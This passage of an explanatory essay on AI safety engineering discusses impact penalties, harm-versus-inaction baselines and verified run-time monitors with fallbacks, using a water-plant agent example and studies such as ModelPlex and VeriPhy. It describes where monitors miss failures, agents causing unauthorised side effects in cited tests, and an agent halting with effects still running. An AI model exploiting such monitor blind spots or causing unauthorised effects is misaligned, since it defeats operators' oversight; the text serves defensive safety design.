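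### A penalty on predicted beliefs

Nayebi's shutdown theorems include an impact penalty for agents that can't observe the whole state of the world. It adapts AUP to the agent's beliefs:

penalty = (1/k) Σᵢ |E_b[uᵢ(S)] − E_b′[uᵢ(S)]|

The k functions uᵢ measure features of the state S on a scale from 0 to 1. E_b is the expected value under the agent's current belief b, and E_b′ is the expected value under b′, its prediction for the next step given its move and the human's reply. The formula doesn't simulate later steps, so opening the valve counts as a change of 2/30 in the measure of free space. If nine other measures don't change, the average change across all ten is 0.0067.

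The July 2025 version assumes that inaction leaves the world unchanged, which Nayebi writes as f(S, a_∅, ∅) = S, so the current belief can serve as the baseline. This assumption removes the drift that makes a halt dangerous, so a comparison over a longer period wouldn't reveal the flood unless the engineers also changed the model of inaction.

The assumption also conflicts with part of the proof once the model includes moving water. Nayebi argues that an optimal agent waits and chooses a truthful message that brings the impact penalty to zero. If water flows in while the agent waits, the agent incurs a penalty of 2/30 whatever message it chooses. In the revised version, water flows in under the baseline too, so waiting with the valve open is not penalized. Closing the valve then incurs a penalty of 2/30, which is a smaller version of the stepwise baseline's problem.

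A penalty that compares averages can also miss a risky command. If a command is equally likely to add 5 litres to the tank or remove 5, the expected free space doesn't change, so the penalty is zero.

### Effects that the measures miss

Nayebi leaves the choice of measures open because the proofs work with any of them. Nayebi's examples are whether the off switch works and whether the power supply is preserved. An agent judged only on these two could flood the floor without penalty, as long as the water didn't reach the electrics.

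Measuring free space alone isn't enough either. An agent that fills the tank and closes the valve uses up 30 litres of free space, and so does one that leaves the valve open and spills 90 litres on the floor. Adding a measure of the water on the floor distinguishes the two. The engineers would need further measures for the bank balance and the number of running helpers.

An impact measure can also lead the agent to cause harm. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It chooses the process that releases the least waste, even if that waste is toxic and the alternative releases a larger mass of harmless oxygen. Changing λ doesn't help, because the agent either stops production or goes on choosing the toxic process.

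Using random measures doesn't avoid this choice, even though they worked in the gridworlds. A random function of the state can depend only on what the state includes. If the environment model has no variable for the scheduled payment, none of the random measures can depend on it, however many are used.

Measures of what remains possible have a further weakness after a halt, because they assume that somebody will act. Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 method rewards an agent for leaving the world in a state where an unknown next task is still achievable. In this method, the next task starts immediately, so whoever performs it could close the valve within a minute, and the agent would lose very little reward for leaving it open. At a halted plant, the next person might not arrive for an hour. The engineers could include that delay in the model, but they would have to know when someone will arrive.

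The same caveat applies to reversibility, which some recent work on language-model agents uses instead of a general measure of impact. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes classes of reversibility for agents' actions. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) bounds the probability that an agent triggers an irreversible action, such as wiring a payment or deleting a database, before its task ends. Opening a valve could pass such a test because the valve can be closed again. But after a halt, someone has to close it before the tank is full.

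Another approach judges side effects against what the user permitted instead of against the inaction baseline. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on 201 office tasks and found unauthorised side effects in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved their goal. Success at a task is therefore weak evidence that the agent caused no unauthorised side effects. To cover effects that continue after the agent halts, the permission has to specify when an action should end as well as when it may begin. If the owner authorises the agent to open the valve but doesn't mention closing it, a flood could follow without the agent issuing any unauthorised command.

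Researchers still use the older penalties. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the stepwise baseline, partly because it gives inaction no penalty. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) replace AUP's auxiliary values with scores from any set of overseers and adjust λ as the agent makes mistakes. This makes the penalty practical for language models. However, the overseers still compare each action with a cautious default in the current state, so the agent could still be penalized for closing an open valve if the default is to do nothing.

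### Harm compared with doing nothing

Impact penalties influence what an agent chooses, but they don't guarantee a limit on its effects. A safety specification can use the same comparison to state one:

P(harm with the agent) − P(harm without the agent) ≤ δ

Suppose an employee has a 1% chance of opening the valve by mistake and flooding the plant if the agent does nothing. A limit of 0.5% on the total probability of a flood would fail every agent that doesn't prevent the mistake, while a limit of 0.5 percentage points on the increase would pass an agent that raises the probability from 1% to 1.2%.

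The verifier has to use the same assumptions when it compares outcomes with and without the agent. Suppose the engineers know only that the employee's chance of a mistake is between 0% and 5%. Comparing the worst case with the agent to the best case without it gives an increase of 5 percentage points, even if the agent does nothing. Assuming the same employee in both cases gives an increase of zero for that agent.

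A comparison of probabilities can still miss harm that the agent causes. An agent that prevents the employee's 1% of floods but causes a different 1% has not increased the probability of a flood. The plant's owner might not mind, but a person injured in one of the new accidents would. Krakovna and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a human has a 10% chance of walking in and breaking a vase. They want the agent to leave the vase alone in the other 90% of cases, so they compare runs with the same chance events. A simulator can repeat a run exactly, but they don't know how to make this comparison outside a simulator.

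The meaning of "without the agent" also matters. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give the model separate transition probabilities, P_∅, for a world in which nobody deploys the agent. They call a result detrimental if its value is lower than that world's. To distinguish a broken vase from a catastrophe, they compare the loss with a second reference value, usually much lower, which is the value of a world unrelated to what people want.

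Deploying an agent that does nothing can have a very different outcome from never deploying one. Once the plant's operators have retired, an inactive agent leaves the village without water service for 48 hours, so an agent that supplies water half the time looks like an improvement. If the owner had never deployed an agent, the operators would still be running the plant, and against that baseline the same agent looks terrible. Carey and Everitt's caution condition avoids the choice between these baselines, but it needs a zero point for human utility.

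To set a limit on the agent's effects compared with a world without it, the engineers need to know what condition the plant was in at the start and how people would have run it since. They also need to decide which outcomes count as harm and how long to continue the comparison after the halt. They can measure the starting condition, but they can't observe how the plant would have run without the agent. The best evidence is probably the plant's earlier records or a similar plant that still has human operators, and those records become less useful every year as the equipment and the village change.

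## Detecting that the model is wrong and falling back safely

An environment model that was accurate when engineers finished a proof can be wrong a year later, because valves wear out and people change their habits. The main response is run-time monitoring, which compares measurements from the running system with the assumptions behind the proof. If a measurement contradicts an assumption, the monitor triggers an action chosen in advance, such as handing over to a simpler fallback controller.

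### Choosing what to check

Seshia and colleagues want a system to monitor its assumptions. Ideally, these should be the weakest assumptions that still prove the requirement, since weaker assumptions fail less often and cause fewer needless alarms. If there is a human operator, the operator should also be able to understand the assumptions, so that the system can explain why it may no longer meet its requirement. Designers may have to accept a stronger assumption that the system can check efficiently.

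Suppose the water plant's agent halts with the valve open and 30 litres of free space in the tank. The weakest assumption that rules out an overflow in the next hour is that the total net inflow never exceeds 30 litres during that hour. Nobody can confirm this until the hour is over. A stronger assumption is that the flow never exceeds 0.5 litres a minute, which a flow meter could check every minute. But that check would raise an alarm at any brief surge, even if the tank had plenty of room. Both assumptions are about the hour after the halt, so the agent can't confirm either one with measurements taken beforehand.

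### How ModelPlex derives a monitor

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) uses a theorem prover to derive the checks from a verified model, so engineers don't have to guess which ones they need. Its running example is a water tank.

1. Engineers verify a model of the controller and the physics together. Here x is the water level, m is the maximum level and f is the flow into the tank, which is negative when the tank drains. The controller runs at least once every ε seconds and may choose any flow with −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε. Even the largest permitted flow can only just fill the tank before the controller runs again, so the level never exceeds m.
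2. The theorem prover works out which pairs of successive measurements the model can explain. The result is plain arithmetic, with a plus sign marking the newer measurement and t⁺ for the time since the controller last ran:

   −1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺, 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε, x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0

3. In every cycle, the monitor puts the latest measurements into these conditions.
4. If any condition fails, a fail-safe action from the verified model replaces the controller's choice.

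Checking whether the level is above m would be simpler, but the tank would already have overflowed by the time that check failed.

At the water plant, suppose the tank has 30 litres free and the flow is 2 litres a minute. The model predicts 28 litres free after a minute, so a reading of 27 would fail the check. Sensors are rarely exact, so a monitor this strict would trigger the fallback constantly. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add expected errors to the model before deriving the monitor. Suppose the sensor shows 3 litres free but may be wrong by 0.5, and the real flow may be up to 10% above the command. A controller that runs every minute may then command at most (3 − 0.5)/1.1, or about 2.27 litres a minute, instead of 3.

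The allowance for errors has to be large because the monitor runs so often. If each check had a 1-in-10,000 chance of a false alarm, a monitor that ran every minute would raise about 53 false alarms a year, or about one a week, and operators may start to ignore them.

ModelPlex produces three monitors, which run at different moments.

| Monitor | When it runs | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Model monitor | At the start of each cycle | Whether the model can explain the change since the last cycle |
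| Controller monitor | Before a command takes effect | Whether the model allows the command |
| Prediction monitor | Before a command takes effect | Whether the command stays safe until the next cycle, even if the physics differs from the model by a stated amount |

### What the theorems guarantee

The model monitor theorem covers the run so far. If the system started in a state that the proof allows, and every pair of successive measurements has passed the check, then the current state is safe. The theorem assumes that the measurements are exact, or within the allowed error if the model includes one.

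The consequences of a failed check depend on which monitor it comes from. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, prove that a fallback can always recover from a bad command, because the command hasn't taken effect yet. If the agent tries to open the valve too far, the monitor can discard the command before the valve moves. They also prove that a system can recover from a departure of the physics from the model, but only if the fallback steps in when the departure begins. The model monitor detects the departure one cycle later, when the extra water is already in the tank.

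The prediction monitor covers that cycle. If its check passed, the system is still safe when the model monitor raises the alarm, provided the departure stayed within the stated amount. Mitsch and Platzer say such a limit is unavoidable, because no controller can guarantee safety if reality can differ from the model without limit between two measurements.

In a simulation of the tank, the controller ran every two seconds. At 4 seconds it chose an unsafe flow, which the controller monitor rejected, and the fail-safe action drained the tank instead. At 12 seconds, a disturbance began adding 0.05 to the rate at which the level rose. The controller monitor couldn't detect this, because the command itself was acceptable. The model monitor detected it at 14 seconds, and the disturbance was small enough for the fail-safe action to keep the tank from overflowing.

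Mitsch and Platzer also derived controller monitors for cruise control, a speed-limit system, a ground robot and the European train control system. Their newer tool derived all but the train system's monitor automatically, in 2 to 23 seconds. Model monitors were harder to produce. For the speed-limit system, the older tool's model monitor contained 19,850 arithmetic and logical operations, compared with 163 in the newer tool's controller monitor. Mitsch and Platzer derived a prediction monitor only for the tank. These results measure how hard monitors are to build, not how often they detect wrong models in practice.

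*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) turns such monitors into machine code and proves that the translation preserves the safety guarantee. In a test, a small robot drove towards an obstacle at up to 25 centimetres a second. When a deliberately faulty controller sped up near the obstacle, the fallback took over about 4.6 centimetres away and the robot stopped about 2.6 centimetres short of it. The proof assumes correct sensor readings, but the robot's laser sensor detects only about 94% of obstacles.

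### When stopping relies on the broken model

Bohrer and colleagues' robot falls back by setting its speed to zero. This is a sensible response to a bad command, because the model of the physics is still accurate and the proof shows that stopping is safe. If a check on the physics fails, the proof no longer shows that stopping is safe, because it relies on a model that has turned out to be wrong.

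When measurements contradict the physical model, Bohrer and colleagues' verified program leaves its control loop and reports an error. Other code may then attempt a recovery, but nobody has verified that code, and they write that the fallback can't be guaranteed to be safe if all the physical assumptions fail.

Stopping can still be useful when some assumptions fail. If the water plant's fallback is to close the inlet valve and then halt, whether it works depends on which part of the model was wrong.

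| What the monitor detects | Possible cause | Result of closing the valve and halting |
|---|---|---|
| The level falls too fast | The village is using more water | No overflow, but the village runs out of water sooner |
| The level rises too fast | Higher pressure in the intake pipe | No overflow, if the valve can close against that pressure |
| The level keeps rising after a command to close | The valve is stuck | The tank overflows |
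| The level reading never changes | The sensor is stuck | Probably no overflow, but the agent can't confirm it |

An alarm doesn't identify the cause of a problem or the right response to it. Leahy and colleagues point out that a monitor can detect that a car is braking less sharply than it should, but can't determine whether the car should brake earlier, stop altogether or drive only in safer conditions. They also want methods that distinguish a system operating outside its intended conditions from a model that describes those conditions wrongly. At the plant, a storm might raise the pressure for a day, or the engineers might have had the wrong figure for the valve from the start. The old proof will apply again once the storm passes, but the engineers have to redo it if the figure was wrong.

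A system that leaves the well-modelled part of its behaviour doesn't always have to stop. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) mentions methods that steer it back towards safety. For example, the plant's agent could drain the tank to half full. But this requires a controller that keeps running, so it doesn't help if an operator has just stopped the agent.

### A backup with weaker assumptions

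In their proposal for guaranteed safe AI, Dalrymple and colleagues address the difficulty with a trustworthy backup system whose world model makes weaker assumptions. The backup can also have an easier task. For example, the agent might have to keep the village supplied and the floor dry, while the backup only has to keep the floor dry.

Suppose the agent is safe whenever assumptions A hold, and the backup is safe whenever weaker assumptions B hold, where B holds in every situation that A does and in some others. The plant is then safe whenever B holds, provided the monitor detects the failure of A and the backup takes over in time. The fail-safe action in ModelPlex usually doesn't rely on weaker assumptions than the controller, because both come from the same model.

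In practice, a backup's assumptions are rarely weaker in this strict sense. A float switch that closes a second valve works without the agent's software, level sensor or demand forecast, but it needs the float to move freely, an assumption that isn't in the agent's proof. The backup therefore relies on fewer things, but the engineers still have to justify the new ones.

Engineers could add another backup for when the float sticks, such as an overflow pipe that carries up to 10 litres a minute to a drain. The pipe needs no power, measurement or handover, but it works only if the drain is clear and the inflow stays within the pipe's capacity. The system still depends on assumptions, but the regress can stop at ones that an engineer can inspect directly, which is a considerable improvement on assumptions about an AI agent's model of a whole plant.

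Backups help much less if the same event defeats several of them, as the tsunami did at Fukushima Daiichi. Suppose the agent's assumptions and the backup's each fail in 1% of years. If these failures are independent, both occur in one year out of 10,000. If half of the agent's failures come from power cuts that also disable the backup, both occur in about one year out of 200.

### A variable that nobody measures

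A monitor can check only what it can measure or infer. ModelPlex allows variables that are irrelevant to the model to change freely, and Mitsch and Platzer give the water's temperature as an example. This avoids pointless alarms, but temperature matters if the water freezes and jams the valve open. The level would keep rising as the model predicts for an open valve, so every check would pass until somebody tried to close the valve.

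Monitors can sometimes infer a missing measurement from others, as the 2018 paper by Mitsch and Platzer discusses. If the plant has a level sensor but no flow meter, the monitor can estimate the flow from the change in level. Suppose the model assumes that at most 3 litres a minute flow in, but the real figure is 5 and the village is drawing 3. The level rises by 2 litres a minute, which is consistent with the model. When the village stops drawing water at night, the level rises by 5 litres a minute. With 30 litres free, the tank fills in 6 minutes, although under the model it should take at least 10.

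The engineers need access to the bank's queue to monitor the payment that the agent scheduled, because measurements of the tank cannot reveal it.

### A violation noticed too late

*Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues, 2016) tested a monitor on a simulated delivery robot. The robot's proof assumed that obstacles move at no more than 0.2 metres a second. If the robot detected a faster obstacle within a certain radius, it braked. Even with a large radius, it still collided with obstacles that were too fast. When the radius was too small, it also collided with obstacles that kept to the assumed limit. Choosing a suitable radius for each obstacle speed reduced the number of collisions.

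The water plant needs a similar margin. Suppose the monitor runs every minute, the valve takes half a minute to close, and a rise in intake pressure doubles the maximum flow from 3 to 6 litres a minute. If the rise comes just after a check, up to 6 × 1.5 = 9 litres can enter before the valve is shut. A tank with 8 litres free could overflow even though the monitor and the valve both worked as designed.

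A prediction monitor could prevent this by closing the valve whenever a check finds less than 9 litres free. The engineers would still have to justify the figure of 6 litres a minute, for example from the width of the pipe.

### A monitor that stops with the agent

The program by Bohrer and colleagues checks at the start of each cycle whether it should stop, for instance because a user has asked it to or the battery is low. If so, the loop and the monitoring both end. Their theorem guarantees that the system is safe at that moment. But a similar program at the water plant could pass every check and stop with the valve open and room for only 30 more litres in the tank, which would then overflow 15 minutes later.

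The halt violates an assumption of ModelPlex's tank model. The model allows any flow that won't overfill the tank before the controller runs again, so its safety depends on the controller running again within time ε, which a halted controller never does. The monitor includes a check for this, t⁺ ≤ ε, but can't evaluate it if the monitor has halted too. If ε is one minute, a monitor that was still running would raise the alarm a minute after the halt, with 28 litres free and 14 minutes left before the overflow.

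To get that warning, the engineers need a monitor that the agent's stop signal doesn't reach. They should start it themselves and give it its own computer and power supply. If it ran in the same container as the agent, stopping the container would stop both. Its permission to operate equipment also mustn't expire when the agent's does.

The monitor also needs a fallback controller that can stop the water. The controller could operate a second inlet valve, in line with the first, that nothing else can open. Closing this valve would stop the water even if the first valve was stuck open or the agent's helper kept sending commands to open it. The controller should have its own level sensor, since a faulty shared sensor could give both systems wrong readings.

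Suppose the fallback controller closes a second valve when the agent misses a cycle, or when a check finds less than 9 litres free. If the tank has at least 9 litres free when the controller starts, the engineers can prove that the inlet won't make the tank overflow while the controller is running. The proof assumes that the flow is at most 6 litres a minute, the level sensor is accurate, the controller checks the level every minute, and the second valve closes within half a minute. It assumes nothing about the agent's program, so it holds even if the agent is faulty.

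The fallback controller will eventually stop too, perhaps when its battery runs out. The engineers could fit a spring that closes the second valve when the power fails, so that the tank stays safe without any program running. The village would still need water, so the controller has to call somebody while it has power. The controller also needs its own stop switch, because it deliberately ignores the agent's. An operator should use that switch only when the second valve is closed or somebody is watching the tank.
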